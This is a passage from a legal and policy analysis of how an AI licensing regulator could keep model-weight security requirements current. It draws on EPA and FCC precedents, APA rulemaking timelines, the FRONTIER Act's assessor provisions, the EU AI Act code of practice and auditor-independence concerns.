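A standard that follows the best practice becomes stricter only when somebody updates it, and American regulators have often been very late. The EPA must review the Clean Water Act's national limits on industrial wastewater, called effluent guidelines, at least every five years, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2024), an advocacy group. The EPA's web page *Industrial Effluent Guidelines*, last updated in March 2026, lists 59 of them. The EPA last revised 42 of the 59 in 1996 or earlier, and 22 of those 42 have not changed since the 1970s, including the guidelines for dairies, glass and rubber.

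The EPA can review a guideline and leave it unchanged, so an old guideline does not prove that the agency missed a review. In the Ninth Circuit's *Waterkeeper Alliance v. USEPA* (2025), environmental groups challenged the EPA's refusal to revise several guidelines. According to a summary on LexBlog, the EPA does not have to revise a guideline just because it is old, but it must determine whether each one still meets the statute's requirements. The National Law Review's *EPA Must Reconsider Developing ELGs for Seven Industries* (2025) reports that the court sent the decision back for seven industries, including petroleum refining and plastics molding, because the EPA had not properly considered advances in wastewater treatment.

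The record on toxic air pollutants is clearer because the statute sets a deadline for each review. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) found that 93 of 169 industrial categories had overdue reviews on November 1, 2021. Of these, 42 were at least five years late, and the EPA had not started reviews for 65. Staff blamed the volume of work, litigation, limited resources and the administration's other priorities. The budget for this work fell from $6.7 million in fiscal 2020 to $3.6 million in 2021.

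Some of these reviews have been years late. The EPA issued its standard for smaller chemical plants on October 29, 2009, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), so the first review was due in October 2017. A consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, called for a final rule by January 15, 2026. The EPA published the rule on April 1 in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), more than eight years after the original deadline. For industrial cooling towers, the latest completed review listed in the EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards for Hazardous Air* dates from April 2006.

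European reviews are slow even when they run on schedule. The 2024 directive sets a goal of reviewing each industry's reference document every eight years and allows up to four years for exchanging information. A technique proven just after one set of conclusions could therefore wait eight years for the next set, then up to four more to be reflected in every permit. The directive also gives existing plants as long as 12 years to meet its new provisions, partly because the Commission has so many reference documents to review.

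An AI regulator would review one industry instead of 169 categories, so workload would be a weaker excuse. But the inspector general found that the first combined review of risk and technology for an industry takes 34 to 74 months, including writing the rule. Congress should therefore require a short yearly review of the evidence on weight security, separate from the longer process of issuing a new rule.

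There also needs to be a consequence for missing a review deadline. From 2015 to November 2021, the EPA completed combined reviews for 55 categories, 54 of them under a court order or consent decree. AI developers' safeguards are mostly secret, so outsiders would have more trouble showing a court that a requirement was out of date. Congress could provide that if the regulator misses a yearly review, the strongest safeguard that has passed government testing becomes the expected measure after 90 days. The regulator could prevent this by publishing its reasons, and a developer could still prove that the safeguard would not work on its systems.

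Updating can also weaken a requirement. In February 2026 the EPA repealed parts of a May 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, according to the official notice in a court filing published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group. An AI regulator should be free to drop a safeguard that attackers have learned to defeat, but it should have to show what changed.

### Making the approach work for AI

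The formula for toxic air pollutants would fail in an industry with four developers, because the "best five" would include all of them and the standard would be the industry average. The EPA did use the five best-performing steel mills, according to a court opinion on FindLaw, but it had more mills to choose from. An AI regulator could follow the single best developer, although one company's choices would then determine its rivals' duties. It should also look outside the industry. The European definition of an available technique covers methods used anywhere, if the operator can reasonably obtain them and they are economically and technically viable.

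Secrecy is a harder problem. Pollution regulators can compare published permits, but publishing each AI developer's defenses would help thieves. The European rules let companies give confidential information to the Commission, which may share it with officials who sign a nondisclosure agreement. Most other participants receive only anonymous data. With only four AI companies involved, their engineers could probably guess whose system the data described.

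The statute should require every license holder to disclose its safeguards, its test results and any attempts to steal from it to a small, security-cleared staff at the regulator. The regulator would publish the level of protection it requires without describing how any company achieves it. The regulator's files would be an attractive target, so its security would have to be at least as good as the developers'.

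Disclosure alone would not show which safeguard is best, but government testers could attack each one with the same team, budget and time limit. If secure hardware stopped nine attacks out of ten and upload limits stopped six, the regulator could defend ranking secure hardware higher at step 3. It still would not know the yearly chance of a real theft, because real attackers choose their own methods and targets. The cost comparison at step 4 would therefore remain approximate, so the regulator should publish a range for each estimate that a developer can challenge.

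A developer may also hide a better safeguard, or decide not to build one, because revealing it could make a voluntary expense permanently mandatory. Conversely, a company that has already installed an expensive system may want the regulator to impose the same cost on its rivals. Mandatory disclosure reduces the first problem and government testing reduces the second, but neither can reveal a safeguard that nobody developed. A testing period like the European one would help by letting a developer try a new safeguard for 18 months, with its existing protections still in place, before the regulator considered requiring it.

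Finally, the best current practice may still be poor. Under the Clean Air Act, the best available control may never allow more pollution than the applicable national emission standards. In an AI statute, the minimum class of attacker that every license holder must withstand could serve as a similar floor. If no developer's security met it, the regulator would have to withhold licenses rather than accept the least bad system as the best available practice.

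## Changing the requirements for every license holder by rule

When a regulator finds that every developer needs stronger protection for its model weights, it can adopt one rule that changes all their licenses. The main difficulty is finishing the rule before attackers find a way around the existing protections.

### Binding licenses already issued

In November 1953 the FCC barred any owner from holding more than five television stations. On the same day it dismissed an application from Storer Broadcasting, which already owned five stations, for another in Miami. The Communications Act entitled applicants to a "full hearing" before a denial, and Storer had not received one. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956). It held that the hearing requirement did not take away the FCC's power to make general rules, and that Congress did not intend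 the FCC to waste time on applications that gave no valid reason for a hearing.

An owner over the limit could still ask the FCC to waive or amend the rule, and would get a hearing if its papers gave reasons that, if true, justified an exception. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit later that year, the judges thought the Supreme Court had upheld the rule because these exceptions were available. But asking for a waiver did not guarantee a hearing. The FCC had argued that "a rule would no longer be a rule" if it did.

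*Storer* mainly concerned new applications. In *WBEN, Inc. v. United States of America* (1968), the Second Circuit considered a rule that changed licenses in the middle of their terms. AM radio signals travel much farther at night, so the FCC licensed many stations to broadcast only by day. In 1967 it let many of these stations start at 6 a.m., before sunrise, with limited power. Stations that broadcast around the clock would immediately suffer more interference. They argued that the FCC could not modify their licenses without an evidentiary hearing for each one.

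Judge Henry Friendly disagreed. Like the scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, he thought individual hearings were useful for establishing facts about one party, but not for setting a policy based on the general characteristics of an industry. Friendly relied on *California Citizens Band Association v. United States* (1967), in which the Ninth Circuit had also let the FCC change existing licenses by rule. He added that a station could seek a waiver if the new rule harmed it in a way the FCC had not considered.

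The court also accepted fairly rough evidence. The FCC had not counted how many listeners would lose service. The court agreed that this would have been an enormous task, and the stations had done little to help. An AI regulator that cannot calculate how many thefts a new control would prevent could make a similar argument, especially if the developers hold the missing data.

A rule can even require a company to give up something it already has. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 1975 FCC rule that required the owners of 16 combinations of newspapers and broadcast stations to break them up by January 1, 1980, unless they obtained a waiver. The owners had about five years to comply.

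These precedents give less secure support to a rule that covers only four companies. More than 4,000 AM stations were operating at the time of *WBEN*. Friendly contrasted that case with an earlier proceeding about whether a single television station in Bakersfield, California, should lose its channel, and he agreed that a rulemaking would not have been enough to change that station's current license. An AI rule is therefore safest if its reasons are general and any developer can ask for a waiver by showing that another measure protects its weights equally well. The statute should also require the regulator to notify each holder directly, since contacting four companies takes almost no effort. The court in *United States v. Daniels* treated publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, as sufficient notice of a rule.

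### New duties and old conduct

An agency that can change license requirements usually cannot apply the change retroactively. In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services changed how it calculated Medicare payments to hospitals, but a court struck down the change because the department had not taken public comments first. In 1984 the department adopted the same method again, applied it back to 1981 and reclaimed money from the hospitals. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that the department could not do this, because a general power to make rules does not cover retroactive rules unless Congress expressly says so.

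*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) gives the usual test for whether a law is retroactive. Landgraf had been sexually harassed at work, and while her appeal was pending, Congress let victims claim damages that had not been available before. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new remedy to her employer's earlier conduct. It asked whether the law would take away rights that a party had when it acted, increase the party's liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on the old law.

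Celtronix won a license at a 1994 auction and was paying for it in installments when the FCC changed the grace periods for late payments in 1997. In *Celtronix Telemetry Inc. v. Fed. Communications Comm'n* (2001), the company argued that the change was unlawfully retroactive. The D.C. Circuit held that the new rule did not violate the APA, which defines a rule as a statement of "future effect." A rule can meet that definition even if it changes the terms of a license that the holder bought earlier. Courts still ask whether such a rule is reasonable, given what holders invested under the old terms. Applicants have less to rely on than license holders, and in *Bachow Commun. v. Fed. Commun. Comm'n* (2001), the same court reaffirmed that the FCC may change its procedure for allocating licenses while applications are pending.

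Suppose an AI regulator issues a rule in March that bans an encryption method starting September 1. The regulator can require developers to re-encrypt weights they stored years earlier, because that is a new duty to act. It can also require them to trace old copies made with the banned method, though a developer could argue that the cost is unreasonable. It cannot fine a developer for using the method in June, when the license still allowed it.

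Congress could authorize retroactive rules, but it would have to choose the conditions carefully. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the Medicare statute now allows a retroactive change only if the Secretary finds that the change is necessary to comply with the statute or that failing to apply it retroactively would be "contrary to the public interest." In an AI statute, the public-interest exception could cover almost any security rule. A drafter who wants predictable licenses should prohibit, without exception, penalties for conduct that the license allowed at the time.

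### Notice and comment, step by step

The APA's ordinary procedure for making a rule is called notice and comment, and most of the delay comes from requirements outside the APA. Mark and Scher describe the reviews and their time limits. To replace a weakened encryption method in every license, an AI regulator would normally have to do the following:

1. Gather evidence that the method is weak, draft the new requirement and explain the reasons for it. The APA sets no time limit for this.
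2. Send the proposal to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant rules for the White House. The review can take up to 90 days.
3. Publish the proposal in the Federal Register and invite comments. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 for a complex rule.
4. Read the comments, answer the significant ones and revise the rule. This step has no fixed limit either.
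5. Send the final rule to OIRA for a second review, again of up to 90 days.
6. Publish the final rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect.

If both OIRA reviews take the full 90 days, the steps with known lengths total 240 to 270 days, not counting time for drafting or answering comments.

The Paperwork Reduction Act can add to the delay. An agency needs White House approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, which could include asking developers for security reports. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the final 60-day review. Some of that time can overlap with the rulemaking. White House regulations treat a reporting duty in a general rule as reaching at least ten people, however many it actually affects, so a regulator with only four license holders would still need approval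 for such a rule.

Many rules have taken much longer. The FCC proposed the ownership limits in *Storer* in August 1948 and adopted them more than five years later. The rule in *WBEN* took from December 1961 to June 1967, partly because the FCC had to negotiate with Canada over interference. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average and ranged from one year to nearly fourteen. These rules were often contentious, and replacing one encryption method should be simpler.

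Comments can still be worth waiting for, because a developer might point out that the new encryption would lock engineers out of a model during an outage, or that a supplier cannot deliver the hardware on time. The published notice also determines who knows to object. In *WBEN*, a Nebraska station stayed out of the proceeding because the FCC's proposal would not have changed its hours, but the final rule cut them. The court rejected the station's complaint because the FCC had made clear that the whole subject was open. An AI regulator should say in its notice which parts of the weight-security condition it might change, so that developers know in time whether to comment.

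### How the pace of AI compares

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the doubling continued at that pace, time horizons would roughly triple during a 180-day rulemaking and grow about a hundredfold in two years.

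The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested, so the horizon would grow between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold over 180 days. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time also depends on the years covered. METR (2026) noted in January that its original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would grow 1.8-fold during the rulemaking.

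A security rule does not necessarily become three times less effective in 180 days. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model that can complete longer ones may be no better at stealing weights from a defended network. Defenders can also use the same models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that progress has been weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, so a regulator should not count on AI to write its next security test.

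But models have improved fastest on tasks whose results a program can check immediately, and these include many steps in a cyberattack, such as getting an exploit to work. The figure is therefore a good reason to quickly update any requirement that assumes a certain level of attack, such as the simulated attack with a $1 million budget. A requirement that two employees approve each copy of the weights depends much less on attackers' abilities and could go years without a change.

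Mark and Scher conclude that an AI agency must be fast, because model designs and safety techniques may advance while a rule is still being researched, before the formal process starts. They urge Congress to exempt an AI licensing regime from the APA's procedures, OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. The argument is much stronger for OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act than for the APA. By their figures, the two OIRA reviews can take 180 days and the paperwork clearance more than 200, while the comment period may take only 30. Removing the comment period would save the least time and take away developers' main chance to correct a mistake. Exempting security rules from OIRA review would also deny a White House one way to quietly favor a company, though it would remove a check on an agency that ignores costs.

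### Faster routes and the check each one needs

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause," when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. Courts are most likely to accept a good cause claim when waiting would itself create the danger. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let aviation agencies adopt, without prior comment, rules for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security threat, even though the agencies acted more than a year after the September 11, 2001 attacks. An AI regulator that had just learned of a working attack on a listed encryption method would have a similar case, since a public proposal could alert thieves before developers were ready.

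An agency that relies on good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invites comments afterward. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw out an interim final rule because the only emergency was one company's financial trouble. Navistar, an engine maker, was about to run out of the credits it needed to sell engines that exceeded a pollution limit, so the EPA let manufacturers sell such engines if they paid a penalty. Competitors that had spent heavily to meet the limit sued. Under *Bowen*, a regulator that loses such a case may be unable to repair the rule later and apply it to the earlier period.

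Once an interim rule is in force, the regulator has little reason to answer public comments quickly. Congress can give it a reason by making every interim rule expire after a fixed period, such as 120 days, unless the regulator has answered the comments and adopted a final version.

The APA also exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. Mark and Scher think this could cover some AI rules, but *WBEN* suggests a narrower reading. The court accepted the exemption for a power limit that came from the agreement with Canada, but doubted that it covered a starting time the agreement did not clearly require. A regulator probably could not skip public comment on an ordinary security rule just because foreign spies want to steal model weights.

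Technical annexes are useful for details that change often. The main rule might require "encryption on the approved list," while an annex contains the list. Changing the annex is still rulemaking, but the APA sets no minimum comment period, and Congress could specify 15 days for annexes and exempt them from OIRA review. The regulator might put major policy into an annex to avoid a longer debate, so the statute should list what an annex may contain. An annex could specify an algorithm or a testing budget, but not a ban on remote access to weights.

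A rule can also include a trigger, a stated event that changes a requirement when it occurs. The public comments once, on the trigger and its consequence, and the regulator has little discretion afterward. The FCC's later rules on installment payments, described in a D.C. Circuit (2009) opinion, worked this way. A company that missed a payment had two quarters to pay, with late fees, and then its license would "automatically cancel." A company called Morris missed the payments on nine licenses in July 2001 and still had not paid by the end of January 2002, the month the FCC began moving its loan servicing to an outside vendor. Automatic cancellation prevents favoritism, but a company that fails to pay because of a clerical mistake loses its license just as one that refuses to pay does.

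For model weights, a trigger should tighten a duty, but a person should make any decision about the license itself. For example, if government testers defeated a listed protection twice within the published budget, the protection could come off the list 60 days later unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it. Neither the regulator nor a developer must be able to stage the triggering event easily, so the testers should not report to the officials who write the rule.

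Guidance is the fastest route, since an agency can publish it without taking comments, but it cannot lawfully create new duties. *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000) concerned an EPA regulation that required air permits to include "periodic monitoring" of emissions. The EPA later issued guidance telling state permitting agencies when to demand more monitoring than existing standards required. The document ended with a disclaimer that it was only guidance and created no rights. The D.C. Circuit found that EPA officials and state agencies nonetheless treated it as binding, and that companies had to accept its terms to get their permits. The court held that the EPA had in effect amended its regulation without notice and comment, and it set aside the whole document.

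An AI regulator would run the same risk if it issued "recommended" access controls and then refused to renew the license of any developer without them. Writing "the holder shall follow current guidance" into each license would make the problem worse, because the guidance would then be explicitly binding. The statute could instead let developers rely on following the guidance as a defense, but bar the regulator from treating a departure from it as a violation.

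### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue the first minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. These must address every subject that the bill requires a framework to cover, including the security of model weights. The Under Secretary must then review the requirements at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate." Every regulation under the bill must follow section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which contains the notice-and-comment procedure and its exceptions.

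The first deadline is ambitious because two full OIRA reviews would use up all 180 days. A statutory deadline allows OIRA to move faster, and a possible schedule would be 60 days for drafting, 20 for each review, 30 for comments and 50 for answering them. But the same 180 days apply to the rules for licensing independent verification organizations and to the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is significant. A new office would have to complete all three while it was still hiring. Large developers must publish their frameworks a year after enactment, so they would have about six months to use the requirements if the Under Secretary finished on time. If the requirements were late, developers might have to write their frameworks before they knew what the minimum was.

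The provision for later updates is too slow for the parts of weight security that depend on attackers' abilities. The bill requires a yearly review but sets no deadline for finishing a revision. The Under Secretary may revise the requirements sooner, and could use the good-cause exception in an emergency. But an official who did only what the bill requires could learn of a new attack just after one review, wait a year for the next and then spend eight months on a rule. The old requirement would remain in force for 20 months, or more than five doublings at METR's rate. The rulemaking section also sets no deadline for developers to revise their frameworks after an update, although it delays changes to the coverage thresholds by 180 days.

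An annual cycle is reasonable for duties such as screening staff or approving copies, and more frequent changes would make it hard for developers to plan. The bill's weakness is that it puts these duties and the technical details on the same schedule. A licensing statute could separate them with a clause like this:

1. *Main duties.* The regulator shall set the main weight-security duties by notice and comment. Each year it shall propose a revision or publish its reasons for not doing so, and it shall decide on any proposal within 180 days.
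2. *Technical annex.* An annex may specify only encryption methods, the time, budget and tools for simulated attacks, and deadlines for detecting intruders and repairing known flaws. The regulator shall review it every three months. It may amend the annex after 15 days of public comment and shall decide within 30 days after comments close.
3. *Urgent changes.* The regulator may amend the annex immediately if it finds that attackers can defeat a listed protection and explains in writing why 15 days of comment would put weights at risk. The amendment expires after 120 days unless the regulator adopts it under paragraph 2.
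4. *Time to comply.* Each change shall apply to all holders from a stated date, at least 30 days after publication unless paragraph 3 applies. A change under paragraph 3 shall allow the time that a competent holder needs to make it safely. The regulator may not penalize conduct before the stated date that the earlier terms allowed.
5. *Waivers.* A holder may use a different measure if it shows that the measure protects weights at least as well. The regulator shall decide within 30 days and publish its reasons, without details that would help an attacker.
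6. *Other reviews.* Amendments to the annex are exempt from OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act.

Under paragraph 2, an ordinary technical change would take effect about 75 days after the regulator proposed it. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about 1.6-fold in that time, compared with threefold during a 180-day rulemaking. A small developer without a legal department might not manage a detailed comment in 15 days. The regulator could help by circulating its test results before it proposes a change, and by allowing a later comment to reopen the question at the next quarterly review.

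## Letting auditors and standards bodies do the updating

Even if the regulator can amend a technical annex quickly, its own staff must notice each new attack and decide how to respond. Congress could give that work to people outside the agency, such as licensed assessors or the committees of engineers who write technical standards. The weight-security condition might then require "defenses that a licensed assessor finds adequate" or "encryption that meets the current edition" of a named standard, and no one would have to amend either wording when attackers improve.

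Somebody still decides how much protection is enough. Under the first wording, an assessor decides how many employees may copy the weights, and under the second, a committee chooses the algorithm. The regulator also keeps some discretion, because it selects the assessors and judges their methods. But unless the statute requires it, a private assessor does not have to take public comments, treat two clients alike or defend its reasoning in court.

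### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves much of the technical judgment to independent verification organizations (IVOs). A large developer's yearly auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, while an IVO also judges whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt from retaining an IVO because it had no revenue.

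To obtain a license, an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce. The plan describes its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will prescribe corrective action and check the results, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. The bill's standard for acceptable mitigation is so loose that an official who wanted to keep out a demanding assessor could probably find some element inadequate.

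Once hired, the IVO reports at least every six months, or more often if it thinks the risks require it. Suppose it finds that forty employees can copy a developer's weights and recommends cutting the number to five. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives sets these deadlines, counted from the day the developer receives the report:

- *Day 0:* The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the developer.
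- *Day 14:* The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
- *Within 7 days of that answer:* The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- *Day 30:* The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report, and the developer's response and the IVO's opinion must reach the Under Secretary within another 21 days. This is much faster than a rulemaking.

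The duty to revoke an IVO's license for obsolete methods is less carefully designed. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, and the bill does not specify whether an IVO may replace a weak test without permission. The licensing rules could let the IVO file the new method and start using it after 15 days unless the Under Secretary objects.

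Under the APA, an IVO would normally get a chance to correct its methods before losing its license, but its clients have less protection. A very large developer must retain a licensed IVO or face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the bill gives it no time to find a replacement if its IVO loses its license. Congress should add a grace period of perhaps 90 days, during which the last set of recommendations would continue to apply.

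### When a developer rejects a recommendation

Section 5 of the bill does not explicitly order a developer to carry out what an IVO recommends. The developer must describe the actions it has taken or intends to take "to implement the corrective actions." It can be fined for failing to respond, denying the IVO access or misleading the Under Secretary. But a developer that replied on time, "We will keep forty people," would have a good argument that it had complied.

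The government could point to two phrases in reply. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations under this section," which implies that some exist, and it directs the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." The Under Secretary might use that power to make some recommendations binding. However, the second phrase appears among the provisions on licensing IVOs and may refer only to their own failures. Section 5 also doesn't include breaking such a rule in its list of violations that carry fines. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide what the phrases mean without deferring to the Under Secretary.

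A developer that refused would still face some risk. The Under Secretary would see the IVO's adverse opinion and could order another assessment. The IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who has separate emergency powers. The Attorney General could also sue if the refusal breached the developer's own framework.

Public pressure might be weak, because the developer must publish the IVO's report but not its own response or the IVO's opinion of that response. If a weakness were serious but did not yet pose an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Under Secretary's clearest remedy would be to issue a rule tightening the minimum requirements for every developer.

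If a developer rejected a recommendation, a better procedure would give the Under Secretary 30 days to read both sides' written arguments and adopt, change or dismiss the recommendation. An adopted recommendation would bind the developer, but the developer could challenge it in court. Making every recommendation binding as soon as the IVO signed it would be quicker, but it would give a private organization a kind of power that the Constitution restricts.

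### What a private body may decide

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form," because it gave private persons power over businesses that might be their rivals. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which producers proposed minimum coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or modify them.

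*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same distinction to a private company that administers the telephone subsidy fund. The company estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate carriers pay. The figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, bars it from making policy and can revise its figures.

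Litigation over horse racing tested how much control the government must keep over a private body that writes rules. In 2020 Congress authorized the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, to write racetrack safety and anti-doping rules for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review. The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules on policy grounds. Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ruled for the amended law. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking provisions in 2024, but held that the Authority still had too much independent power to enforce the rules.

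In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three appeals court decisions on the amended law and sent the cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. Those rulings are no longer binding precedent, so a drafter should check what the appeals courts have held since. The D.C. Circuit has also been wary of private enforcement. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), it temporarily barred the brokerage industry's private regulator from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

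An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would probably survive this kind of challenge because it makes recommendations and the government decides. A private assessor that could shut down a developer's model until the developer cut staff access would be much more vulnerable.

### Adopting outside standards

Agencies often adopt technical standards written by others, a practice called incorporation by reference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor owners to follow parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels. Federal regulations normally limit incorporation to the edition the government has approved, so an agency must amend its rule to adopt a new edition.

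That keeps the decision with the agency, but the requirement can become very old. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration based its flammable liquids rule on the 1969 edition of a fire code that its publisher has revised many times since.

The alternative is to require compliance with the standard "as amended," so that each revision applies automatically. The committee would then make law for every license holder, including companies with no seat on it. If engineers from the largest developers controlled the committee, they could require a type of secure hardware that only their employers had, an arrangement much like the one in *Carter Coal*. A standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology would avoid that objection because the institute is a federal agency, but developers would still need notice of each change.

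The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the SEC recognize accounting principles set by a private body that meets certain conditions, including having procedures for dealing promptly with emerging issues. The SEC recognized the Financial Accounting Standards Board in 2003 but kept its own authority to set accounting rules.

An AI statute could similarly let a new edition of a listed security standard take effect after 45 days unless the regulator rejected or changed it. The regulator would take public comments during that time. *Consumers' Research* gives some support for treating the regulator's silence as approval, but only where the regulator has real control over the result. Standards bodies often charge for copies, so the statute should require free public access to any edition that binds license holders.

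### Europe's code and its late standards

The European Union's AI Act uses outside drafters, but their work gains legal effect only after a government decision. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission and a board of national representatives then assessed it as adequate.

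A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. It must then adopt the listed safeguards or others that achieve the same objectives. The developer can therefore choose its methods, much as it could under a performance requirement, but it also sets part of the target.

Developers can choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. This approach gives American drafters a useful way to adopt outside expertise without making it compulsory.

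Under the AI Act, harmonized standards are meant to give companies firmer protection. European standards organizations write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

The process has been slow. In May 2023 the Commission requested a first set of standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organizations missed it, and partly for that reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties on those systems. Drafting the Code of Practice took only about ten months, but it was also two months late.

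### The White House Accord

American developers have voluntarily promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The Accord creates no legal duty, though its text suggests that Congress or regulators might eventually codify the measures.

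The signers set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the White House's account of what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do:

- *By December 31, 2026:* form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place.
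- *By January 31, 2027:* have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. Each company will write its own standards, so one might let forty people copy its model weights and another five, and both could receive a clean report.

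The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out major risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gaps are clear without Desai's testimony.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, proposes definitions that would exclude evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that have other significant business with those companies. They would also exclude any payment that depends on the findings. The FRONTIER Act would write similar limits into law for yearly compliance auditors by banning financial interests between the auditor and the developer and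 payment based on results. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, whose judgments matter more, to the Under Secretary.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The case for private assessors rests largely on expertise and competition. King expects a market for IVOs to attract former AI company engineers and experts from safety institutes, and thinks developers will avoid assessors known to be slow or incompetent. The approach draws on a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic for "regulatory markets," in which government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

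But a developer that is allowed to choose its IVO can avoid a strict one as easily as a slow one. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and for decades financial regulators wrote those ratings into their rules. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

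Competition did not correct the problem. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of a third large agency, Fitch, in corporate bond ratings. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more favorable and less accurate at predicting default.

The Under Secretary would have more power over IVOs than the SEC had over rating agencies before 2006, when Congress first gave the SEC a real system for supervising them. But the AI market is riskier in other ways. An IVO might have only three or four possible clients, so losing one could ruin it. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it removes a reason to be careful.

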